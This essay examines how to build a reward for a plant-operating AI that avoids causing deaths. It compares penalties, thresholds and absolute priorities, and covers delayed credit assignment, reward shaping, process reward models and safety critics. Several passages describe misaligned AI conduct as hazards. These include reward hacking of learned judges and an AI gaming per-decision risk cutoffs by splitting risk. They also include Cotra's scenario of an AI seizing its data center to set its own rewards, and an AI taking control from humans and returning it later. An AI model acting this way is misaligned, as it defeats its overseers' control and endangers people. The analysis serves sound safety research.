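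Whether the AI kills the customer's victim depends on what "cause" means. In a wide sense, anything that made a difference to the death helped cause it, including the AI's answer. In a narrow sense, only the murderer caused it, but Woollard and colleagues say it is still unclear how to define that sense. The wide sense covers far too much, because almost anything an AI does could affect who dies decades later. Mogensen and MacAskill, whom Woollard and colleagues cite in their notes, argue that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm, so unforeseeable benefits may not cancel out unforeseeable harms.

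Anthropic avoids part of this problem by writing a rule about the help its Claude models give instead of about deaths. One of its "hard constraints" is that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic values such rules because they make a model's behavior more predictable and easier to test, but accepts that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

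Own-act risk resembles what philosophers call an agent-centered constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines this roughly as a moral reason against a type of action without an equally strong reason to stop others from doing it. An AI that minimized total deaths would kill one person to prevent two murders, which someone under such a constraint would not do.

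An AI scored on lifetime risk can make similar trades within its own career, taking a small risk of killing today to remove a larger one next year. Lifetime risk also reaches 100% as soon as the AI kills someone, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid a second killing. Measuring the expected number of killings would fix that, but no single quantity handles all four cases well. Own-act risk is probably the best starting point, with a smaller penalty for failing to help and separate protection for people's freedom.

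### Why the target cannot be zero

Whichever quantity the designers choose, they can't require it to be zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that driving a friend to the airport is permissible even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Even Plan A carries some risk, and closing the plant could kill people who depend on its products. If a calculator gave the same failing mark to every plan with any risk, all plans would get that mark and the AI would learn nothing.

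In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) also considers the opposite rule, which absolutely forbids an action only if it is certain to violate the prohibition. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply, and it would not forbid playing Russian roulette with one of the workers.

### A penalty, a threshold or an absolute priority

The plant's designers chose a finite penalty of 1,000 units per death, so a large enough reward can outweigh a death. If deferring inspections earned 20 units instead of 12, Plan B would score 10 and beat Plan A's 9.9. A plan certain to kill a worker would score highest if it earned over 1,000 units more than the alternatives.

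The penalty also has to grow with how much the AI controls. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues this for an AI that should obey an instruction to shut down. If obeying has a fixed finite weight, enough other tasks can outweigh it, so the weight has to grow with the number of tasks.

Another option is to cap the benefits. If a death subtracted 1,000 units from a plan's score and earnings could never add more than 100, a plan certain to kill someone would never be worthwhile, but one with a risk just under 10% could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same figures for a case in which the benefit is lives saved. That case shows a drawback of the cap, which is that each additional life saved has to count for less than the one before.

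Making the penalty infinite does not work either. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so all three score minus infinity and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Plan A and Plan B would tie for the same reason.

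An absolute priority avoids this by keeping two scores. If p is a plan's risk of killing and v is its earnings, the calculator ranks (p, v) above (p′, v′) when

p < p′, or p = p′ and v > v′

This puts the three medicines in the right order. But two real plans almost never have exactly the same risk, so earnings would almost never matter. The AI would give up all the plant's income to lower the risk from 0.0100% to 0.0099%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "implausibly fanatical".

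Benavoli and colleagues note that an AI with "do not kill" as its top priority might refuse to drive to get someone a coffee. They still recommend giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, because it is relatively clear what obeying one involves.

A threshold forbids any plan whose risk is above some cutoff and lets the AI choose among the rest by earnings. With a cutoff of 0.1%, Plan A passes and Plan B fails, which is the right result. But it is hard to justify 0.1% over 0.2%. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives the example of someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend that afternoon. It is unclear why going would be fine if the chance of breaking a promise is 27% but strictly forbidden at 28%.

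Tarsney derives a 50% cutoff for the simplest cases from the principle that you should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of moral value and more likely to reach some level. But that cutoff would allow both plans at the plant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found no good general guidance on defining thresholds, so it looked for common ground across fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

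Thresholds also have trouble with risks that add up. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting them. You may shoot a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who endangers others by accident, and you don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

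Suppose the cutoff is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows you to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both. If you instead judge each shot separately, the rule allows you to kill both with two bullets but not with one bullet that goes through both.

Some philosophers have replied that the cutoff should apply to each potential victim separately. Huemer objects that this would favor spreading risk over many people. A cutoff of 0.1% would allow a plan that exposes 10,000 people to a 0.09% risk of death each, killing nine on average, but forbid one that exposes a single person to a 0.11% risk.

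An AI in training could learn to exploit a cutoff that applies to each decision separately. Plan B's 1% risk might come from 20 deferred inspections with a risk of about 0.05% each, all of which would pass a 0.1% cutoff.

Barrington combines a threshold with an absolute priority. The AI rounds each plan's expected number of deaths to the nearest multiple of some unit, chooses the plan with the lowest rounded figure, and uses everything else only to break ties. With a unit of 0.001, Plan A's 0.0001 expected deaths round to zero and Plan B's figure stays at 0.01, so the AI chooses Plan A however much Plan B earns. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people does not round to zero, because it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

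To stop an AI from splitting one killing into many small risks, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the AI has taken some risk. This works much like a lifetime risk budget, and somebody still has to decide how large to make it.

Barrington also gives an argument for absolute rules that doesn't depend on whether they are morally correct. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, the AI is far more likely to be misaligned than to have reached a conclusion we would want it to act on. This strongly supports a flat ban on mass killing, but it doesn't help much with valve inspections, where a small risk may well be reasonable.

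A finite penalty is more practical for training because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single finite number as its reward. Designers can approximate a threshold by making the penalty rise steeply above the cutoff, whereas an absolute priority would require the AI to learn two separate values for every plan.

### Connecting the calculator to the concept

A simple program can detect sugar on the tongue because sugar triggers a sensor, but no sensor responds to "human", "kill" or "cause". The grounding problem is that programmers can't write code that refers to these concepts, because they exist only in the AI's world model, where they are unlabeled.

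Programmers could try to make the connection with examples. People would go through videos second by second and label each killing. Training would then adjust a detector to respond to whatever activity in the world model best predicted the labels, and the calculator would penalize plans that triggered the detector.

The detector might learn to respond to things that usually accompany killing in videos, such as blood or screaming. A plan to skip an inspection involves neither, even if it leads to a death nine years later. The labelers would also have to agree on how to label cases like the collapsed worker and the customer's murder. And if the world model keeps learning after deployment, its representation of killing may change until the detector no longer matches it.

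A language model used as the calculator can work from a written definition instead. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", an AI that follows moral rules regardless of the benefits of breaking them. The constitution forbids murder, treats doing harm as more serious than allowing it, distinguishes intended harm from merely foreseen harm, and leaves room for exceptions in catastrophes. A definition like this makes the concept much easier to find, but the model still has to judge whether a particular work order falls under it.

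### Final states and the course of events

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes distinguishes goals about the state of the world after a plan is finished from goals that can also depend on what happens along the way. His example is a paperclip-making AI that scores how well each plan fits the concepts "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores.

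Someone could check the first goal by counting paperclips at the end, but the final state isn't enough to check the second. An AI could take control away from people and give it back much later, so that they "ultimately wind up in control" without having remained in control.

Never killing humans is also a goal about what happens along the way. An AI that only needed a certain number of people to be alive at the end of the decade could kill some and replace them. Barrington describes an extreme version, in which an AI that maximizes well-being replaces humanity with beings that turn resources into well-being more efficiently. If the goal were for the plant's staff to be alive and free on the last day, the AI could lock them up until the day before. To penalize these plans, the calculator would need to read the plan or a record of what happened.

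Byrnes expects that an AI, like a person, could learn concepts that extend over time. For example, the concept of "going to the football game" includes what you do now, what you will do later, and what you expect to happen at the game and afterward. He is less sure what the AI would do with a plan so strange that the concept no longer clearly applies. He suggests that the AI could detect such plans and either mark them down or ask a human, but he considers this a hard, open question. Combining the two scores also requires choosing among a penalty, a threshold and an absolute priority.

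A commenter on the post thought the proposal too abstract and challenged Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical formula for a simple toy environment. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines a related property, shutdown instructability, and proves that an AI with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user. A similar definition of "never kills" would have to specify what counts as causing a death.

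## Carrying a late outcome back to earlier steps

Suppose the plant's AI issues one work order a day. On day 1 it defers a valve inspection, and on day 1,001 the valve bursts and kills a worker. The reward calculator subtracts 1,000 units. By then the AI has issued a thousand other orders, and it has to identify the one from day 1 as the mistake. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Several standard methods for it work well when the outcome occurs often enough.

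### Discounting

A discount factor of 0.99 per step shrinks a penalty 1,000 steps away to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of its size. On day 1, the death on day 1,001 subtracts only 0.04 units from the AI's discounted total. If deferring the inspection saves 0.1 units, the AI gets a higher total by deferring, even if the death is certain.

Designers can raise the discount factor γ. At 0.9999, the same death lowers the return on day 1 by about 905 units. But a higher factor also makes learning noisier. As a rule of thumb, a learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.9999. Over 10,000 steps, the effect of a single work order is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. For a task with a fixed end, designers can remove discounting by setting γ to 1. But the task of never killing anyone has no fixed end, so without discounting the return may be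 an endless sum with no finite value.

### Passing the penalty back

Monte Carlo learning waits until a run ends, then credits each step with all the reward that came after it. Every order before a death gets the same penalty, so the learner has to average over many runs to find out which orders mattered. Plan A, which carries out every inspection, scores 7.9 units higher per run on average than Plan B, which defers them, but a single death changes a run's total by 1,000. The learner would need about 640 ten-year runs of each plan for the difference to reach two standard errors, and about six of the Plan B runs would include a death.

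Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. After each step it adjusts its estimate of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment goes. Suppose a neglected valve is first overdue for inspection, then corroded, then leaking, and finally bursts. All the estimates start at 0, α is 0.1, and we ignore discounting. The first time a burst kills someone, the estimate for "leaking" drops to −100. The estimates for "overdue" and "corroded" stay at 0, because the state that followed each of them still had an estimate of 0. The next time a valve goes from corroded to leaking, "corroded" drops to −10. When a later valve goes from overdue to corroded, "overdue" drops to −1.

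So the penalty moves back one step per pass, and here it shrinks tenfold each time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

After the first death, the learner has a low estimate for leaks. If a corroded valve then starts to leak, the estimate for "corroded" falls, even if nobody else dies. Temporal-difference learning can therefore teach from an estimate as well as from an outcome, though in this case the estimate itself came from a death.

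### Redistributing the return

RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) moves the reward to the step responsible for it. It trains a neural network on the records of finished runs to predict each run's total reward. The prediction changes as the network processes a record step by step, and RUDDER gives each step a reward equal to the change at that step. If the prediction falls from 10 to −5 when the network reaches the deferred inspection, the deferral gets a reward of −15.

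The redistributed rewards add up to the same expected total as before for any policy, so the best policy stays the same. In the ideal case, the AI has no later rewards to account for and can judge an action by its average immediate reward. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than a form of temporal-difference learning that updates many earlier steps at once. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

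*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two of the variants that followed. One learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the total. The other is cruder and spreads the total evenly over all the steps.

RUDDER's network learns only from completed runs. If nobody died in those runs, the network has no death to trace back to the deferral, and the deferral may even get a positive reward for saving money. Monte Carlo learning also has no penalty to add up, and the temporal-difference estimates stay at their starting values. All of these methods carry back outcomes that have occurred, so someone has to supply an outside estimate for an outcome that hasn't.

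### Potential-based reward shaping

If the risk estimator can estimate the danger on day 1, the calculator can penalize the AI for it on day 1. Researchers call such an addition to the ordinary reward "shaping", and careless shaping can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a simulated bicycle that got a bonus for moving toward a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A calculator that rewarded the plant's AI for lowering the risk, without penalizing it for raising the risk, would have the same flaw. The AI could repeatedly defer an inspection and then carry it out, collecting a bonus each time the risk fell.

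Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. At each step the calculator adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where s′ is the next state. For the plant, they could set the potential to minus the death penalty times the estimated probability of a death:

Φ(s) = −1,000 × p(s)

Here p(s) is the estimated probability, in state s, of a death before the decade ends. A risk of 1% gives a potential of −10, and a risk of 0.01% gives −0.1. Without discounting, the AI loses 10 units of reward for every percentage point of risk it adds and gains 10 for every point it removes.

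Over a run of three steps, the added rewards come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. With discounting and T steps, the discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designers set the potential at the end of every run to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The AI's choices cannot affect the starting state, so adding this sum to the reward cannot change which policy is best.

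According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment or its rewards, no other way of adding rewards for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

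The plant example illustrates the guarantee. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.01% until the AI chooses a plan, and there is no discounting.

| | Plan A, no death | Plan B, no death | Plan B, one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 10 | 12 | −988 |
| Added when the AI chooses the plan | 0 | −9.9 | −9.9 |
| Added by the end of the decade | +0.1 | +10 | +10 |
| Total | 10.1 | 12.1 | −987.9 |

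Shaping speeds up learning because the AI loses 9.9 units of reward on the day it chooses to defer inspections under Plan B, instead of waiting years for a sign that something is wrong. But the AI regains those units by the end, and if nobody has died, Plan B still finishes 2 units ahead.

An AI that has experienced only runs without deaths will therefore come to prefer Plan B once it learns to expect the refund. With the final potential at zero, shaping can help an AI learn sooner what it would eventually have learned from the outcome reward, but it can't help it learn anything more. If a programmer forgot to include the penalty for deaths, even a perfect risk estimate used for shaping would leave an AI that maximizes earnings.

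Shaping also preserves any short-sightedness that comes from discounting. At γ = 0.99, while the risk stays at 1%, the calculator adds 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or 0.1 units, at every step, which gradually offsets the penalty it gave when the risk rose. If preventing a death 1,000 steps away was not worthwhile to an AI without shaping, it still won't be with shaping.

### What happens during learning

The theorem covers the best policy, which an AI reaches at the end of learning, if at all. People can die while the AI is still learning.

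Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this on a 9 × 9 grid. Their agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and it could see only a small area around itself. It earned an ordinary reward only for reaching the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward.

They compared agents without shaping to agents with two different potentials, using ten runs of each. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava, and the other on the length of the shortest safe route. With the wider field of view, the results were:

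| | Reached the goal after training | Died in the first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 76% of episodes | 22.5% of episodes |
| Straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest safe route | 93% | 28.9% |

The shortest-route potential clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential made no reliable difference to learning, but it more than doubled the early deaths.

The deaths come from the rule that the final potential must be zero. Both potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava raised the potential and earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, a step into the lava earned about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned about 0.12. The added rewards still came to the same total over a whole episode, so dying was never the best choice, but the untrained agents had not yet learned that.

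Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that, like the one for the bicycle, rewarded progress but did not penalize moving away from the goal. The agents did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs, and in tests they went in loops in almost every episode.

At the plant, a death would earn the AI the same kind of bonus, because it ends the run and returns the 1,000 × p units deducted earlier for the risk. The ordinary penalty of 1,000 more than cancels this bonus if somebody records the death, but if nobody does, the AI keeps the bonus and gets no penalty.

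### Stopping before the outcome

Developers can't wait ten years for each training run to finish. Suppose they stop each run after one year, when the deferred inspections have not yet done any harm and the estimated risk under Plan B is still 1%. If they leave the potential at its last value instead of setting it to zero, the AI gets no refund.

Without discounting, Plan B then earns 1.2 units for the year and loses 9.9 for the added risk, a total of −8.7. Plan A earns 1 unit and loses nothing. The AI can learn that Plan A is better even though nobody has died in any run, because the last estimate replaces the outcome.

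This gives up the guarantee. If the estimator wrongly put the risk of Plan B at 0.02%, the penalty would be only 0.1 units, and Plan B would beat Plan A with a total of 1.1. With the zero rule, a mistake in the estimate can slow learning but can't change which plan is best.

The trade can be worthwhile even in ordinary tasks. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only reaching a goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, all runs that miss the goal get the same return. The paper therefore doesn't set the final potential to zero, which strengthens the effect on learning but may change the best policy.

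Discounting affects how much the potential at the last step counts. In the lava experiments, episodes had a time limit of 324 steps. At γ = 0.99, the potential at that point was discounted to about 4% of its value. In a plant run of 365 steps at γ = 0.9999, it would be discounted to about 96%.

### Charging for the level of risk or for its change

It may seem simpler to penalize the AI at every step for its current risk. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares, on robot-like control tasks, rewarding the current value of some quantity with rewarding only improvements in it.

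Suppose the penalty for a death is 1,000 units, and the AI raises the probability of a death from zero to 1% and leaves it there for 100 steps. Penalizing the level of risk subtracts 10 units at every step, which adds up to the full penalty for a death. Penalizing the change in risk subtracts 10 units once, which equals the expected harm.

Penalizing the level of risk would make the AI far too willing to sacrifice other rewards for safety. If it took over a plant with a worn valve that had a 1% chance of killing someone within 100 days, it would give up as much as 1,000 units of other reward for an immediate repair that prevents an expected harm of 10 units. It might also shut the plant down just to stop the penalties.

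Penalizing the level is right if the 1% is a new risk at every step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one death would then be 63%, and the expected number of deaths would be one if the plant kept running after each accident. So before designers choose how to set the penalty, they need to know whether the estimator's figure is the probability of a death at this step or at any time from now on.

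When reward depends on changes in estimated risk, the AI can be penalized or rewarded just for learning something. Suppose one valve in five is corroded and has a 5% chance of killing someone, while the rest are safe. The estimated risk for an uninspected valve is 1%. If an inspection finds corrosion, the estimate rises by four percentage points and the AI loses 40 units, although the inspection harmed nobody. If the valve is sound, the AI gains 10 units.

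With an accurate estimator, these rewards average zero, since one fifth of −40 cancels four fifths of 10. But if the estimator puts the risk of an uninspected valve at only 0.5%, the AI loses 45 units for finding corrosion and gains 5 for finding none. That is an average loss of 5 units per inspection, so the AI would learn not to inspect.

### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

Much of the practical work on rewarding steps by their estimated chance of success has used language models that solve problems in writing. Researchers call a model that scores each step a process reward model, and one that scores only the finished answer an outcome reward model.

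Human judges can score the steps, but this is expensive. In 2023, Shao, Xu and colleagues automated the scoring in *Math-Shepherd*. They had a language model continue a math solution eight times from a given step, and scored the step by the share of continuations that ended with the correct answer. To train the process reward model, they used a simpler label, which was 1 if any of the eight was correct and 0 if none was.

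They labeled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 solutions to harder ones in this way, then used the process reward model to train the language model Mistral-7B. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school test, compared with 81.8% when trained with an outcome reward model. On the harder test, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. Step scores therefore gave a modest gain over outcome scores, though current models do far better on both tests.

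*Math-Shepherd* rewards a step according to the chance of success after it. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for rewarding the change in that chance, which they connect to the potentials of Ng and colleagues. In one of their examples, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, while a step from a weaker position raises it by 20. A search that ranks steps by the resulting chance of success keeps the harmful one, because its chance is still the higher of the two.

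The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. If the prover is the same model being trained, the step rewards lead to exactly the same updates as the outcome reward alone. If the prover is so strong that it almost always succeeds, or so weak that it almost always fails, the chance hardly changes from step to step. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover between these extremes works best, and that it can even be weaker than the model being trained.

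Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their method needed a fifth to a sixth as much data as outcome rewards and reached accuracy more than 6% higher. Earlier automated process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

A risk estimate for the plant also needs a prover, which here is an assumption about who will run the plant later. Deferring an inspection adds no estimated risk if the assumed crew is so expert that it catches every bad valve in time, or so careless that somebody will die anyway. In both cases, the AI would give up nothing for Plan B.

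The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, which it released in January 2025, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a trained model as the judge leads to reward hacking, in which the AI gets high reward in a way the designers did not want.
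- Retraining the judge takes extra work.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with simple rules that checked its answers and their format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a learned reward model that scored helpfulness. The language model could learn to write answers that the reward model rated highly while its complex reasoning got worse.

At the plant, the first of these problems is the easiest, since each work order is a natural step. Judging whether an order is correct is harder than judging a line of algebra, because the same order could be safe or could kill someone, depending on the condition of a valve that nobody has inspected.

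More recent work uses the trained model's own probabilities in place of a separate judge. Wang's *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* does this for agents that answer a question by searching for information over several turns. After each turn, the method measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), the reward for each turn is the change in this probability, except for the last turn, which gets the outcome reward. Before any rescaling, the rewards for the earlier turns add up to the last measured probability minus the first. No later term cancels this sum, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not apply.

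The measure tracks success to some extent. Across 3,972 runs examined in *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward, the total gain averaged 4.06 for runs with correct answers and 2.10 for runs with wrong ones. According to the paper, part of this gap may be because some questions were easier than others. *TreeHCA* (2026) assigns credit to each turn using the agent's probability of success under its current policy. All these methods need the correct answer during training.

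### Why this does not carry over to deaths

*Math-Shepherd* used at least 3.5 million continuations, and a large share of them must have ended with a correct answer for the method to work as well as it did. Eight continuations would be nearly useless for estimating the risk of a death, because under Plan B all eight would pass without one 92% of the time. For each step it scored, the calculator would need about 10,000 continuations to estimate Plan B's 1% risk with a standard error of a tenth of its size, and about a million to estimate Plan A's 0.01% equally well.

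A language model can also restart a written solution from any step, because it needs only the text up to that point to continue. Operators can rerun a plant from day 1 only in a simulation.

A math problem also has an answer key. If the process reward model overrates a clever-looking step, the final answer still comes out wrong, often within minutes, and the outcome reward can correct the error. If the reward model overrates the safety of a step at the plant, the AI gets no such correction until somebody dies. The experiments with reasoning therefore give good evidence that step rewards can speed up learning when the outcome is quick and easy to check, but very little evidence about using them when it isn't.

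### Paying a best guess now and revising it later

One proposal is to reward the AI immediately according to the best available guess, then change the reward as more information arrives. In the discussion of *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how a company might train a very capable AI by human feedback, Cotra describes this as a natural thing for the company to do. Suppose the AI defers an inspection and gets a reward that day. If an audit two years later shows that the deferral was dangerous, the company lowers the recorded reward and repeats the training update with the new figure.

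This scheme teaches the AI to plan for the long term without ever pausing training to wait for results. It also gives the AI less reason to fool the current evaluator, since a later audit may take the reward away.

When deaths are rare, however, revising the reward can undo what the AI learned from the penalty. Suppose the company deducts 9.9 units from the AI's reward for choosing Plan B, and nobody has died by the end of the decade. If the company replaces its estimate with the actual result, it restores the 9.9 units, and the AI learns that deferring inspections was worthwhile. This will happen at 99 plants out of 100. The company would do better to revise a reward only when it learns that the estimate was wrong, for example because a valve was corroded all along, and not when the AI was merely lucky.

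A revision can't undo an irreversible outcome, and neither can any other penalty that follows it. No revision will happen if nobody is left to make it, or if the AI has taken control of the computers that store its rewards.

Cotra argues that revising rewards could even encourage an AI to take control, because training would favor whatever behavior gets the most reward after all the revisions. A capable AI might therefore accept low rewards for a while if this let it seize the data center and then set its own rewards.

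One objection is that this assumes the AI wants reward for its own sake, whereas training might produce one that dislikes hurting people. Cotra replies that the AI would have the same incentive if it wanted something else that high long-run reward tends to help it get, such as more copies of itself.

If no revision comes, the provisional reward becomes final. The scheme is then a form of approval reward, which scores each action by how useful an overseer expects it to be. A company that estimated the risk of Plan B at 0.02% on day 1 would have trained its AI to defer inspections, and would have no later result to show the mistake.

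## Estimating the probability of an outcome never seen in training

The company's estimate of 0.02% for Plan B's risk was off by a factor of fifty. Researchers have tried to get better estimates from the warning signs that precede a catastrophe, people's judgments of imagined futures, forecasts, worst-case bounds and the AI's internal workings. These methods either use knowledge of deaths from outside the AI's experience or require the AI to cause a few deaths.

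### Warning signs

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem of agents forgetting dangers they have learned to avoid. An agent that has learned to stay away from a cliff stops producing records of falls. Its network is trained on fewer and fewer of the old falls, until it forgets them and the agent walks off the cliff again. A larger penalty doesn't help once the falls have dropped out of the training data.

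Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. Each time the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model learns to tell the two apart. Its output F(s), a number between 0 and 1, serves as the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. The agent then moves its estimates toward

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

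where r is the ordinary reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state s′, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

In one test game, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher they stand, but dies if they go over the edge. An ordinary agent learned to keep back from the edge, but later began always walking uphill. Agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. On the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher than ordinary ones but died about as often.

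In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a short k kept failing because their fear model predicted danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. Lipton and colleagues increased k to 20 moves. At the chemical plant, where a deferral on day 1 kills someone on day 1,001, k would have to be at least 1,000 days. The algorithm would then store nearly three years of work orders as dangerous, most of them harmless, and would need many deaths to learn which ones had led to them.

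F(s) also overestimates the probability of danger, because the algorithm trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, although dangerous ones are rare. If one day in 1,000 at the plant is dangerous, a day with a 1% chance of being dangerous would get a fear score of about 91%. Designers who multiplied that score by the 1,000-unit penalty would subtract about 910 units from the AI's reward instead of 10. They could correct for this only if they knew how common dangerous days are.

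Overestimates from the fear model do little harm for the purpose Lipton and colleagues had in mind. They prove that if the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then training with a perfect fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. But the danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe, so until then the fear model has no examples of danger to learn from.

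### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the chance that an action leads to a failure at any later time. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained one by temporal-difference learning in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). The estimate is 1 in a failed state, and otherwise the discount factor γ times the estimate for the next state and action. Before the agent acts, the algorithm removes any action whose estimated risk exceeds a cutoff and picks from the rest.

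The critic learned about failures by training first where they do little harm, such as in a simulation or on a robot moving slowly, before moving to the real task. In the experiments, which were all simulated, a four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. During the second stage it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time. Lowering the cutoff made the agent more cautious. It crossed the bridge when the cutoff was 20%, but took the long way around when it was 5%.

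Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the agent stays within the cutoff throughout the second stage, under four assumptions:

- After the first stage, the critic's estimates are exactly right.
- The first stage covered every state and action that comes up in the second.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- Any step that can lead to a failure does so with a probability above the cutoff.

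Only the proof, not the experiments, relies on these assumptions. The last one excludes the case that matters most here. For example, a neglected valve with a 0.1% chance of bursting on a given day would violate it at any cutoff of 0.1% or higher.

Discounting shrinks a critic's estimate of a distant risk, just as it shrinks a distant penalty. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a critic would estimate the probability of a certain death 1,000 steps away as about 0.00004, which is lower than the probability of a death under Plan A.

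*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) omits the harmless first stage. The critic learns while the agent acts, from a signal that marks each failure, and is trained to overestimate risk. An extra training term raises its risk estimates for actions the agent currently favors and lowers them for actions already in the records. Unfamiliar actions therefore look dangerous to the critic until the agent has evidence about them. Before each move, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes one whose estimated risk is below the cutoff, or the one with the lowest estimated risk if none passes.

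Across five simulated robot tasks, this method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures remained even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent learning purely online from such a signal has to fail a few times. They also prove that if the permitted rate shrinks fast enough, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Failures then become rarer over time, but their total can still grow without limit.

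This may be good enough for leaks and minor injuries, and a critic trained on leaks could also help predict deaths if both have the same causes. If the records contained no failures of any kind, a cautious critic's estimates would mostly reflect how unfamiliar an action was. But an unfamiliar action can be safe, and deferring an inspection can be dangerous even if it is the most familiar action in the plant.

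### Judging imagined futures

People know that falling off a cliff is dangerous without having tried it, so they can label a simulated fall as unsafe. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that relies on this ability. ReQueST first trains a model of how the environment behaves, then uses it to generate hypothetical sequences of events. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains a reward model on the labels. The agent acts only after this training, by planning with both models.

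The method chooses which futures to invent, since random ones would waste the user's time. It looks for four kinds:

- futures on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- futures that the reward model rates very highly, which may expose a way to cheat
- futures that it rates very badly, which adds examples of danger
- futures unlike any the user has labeled so far

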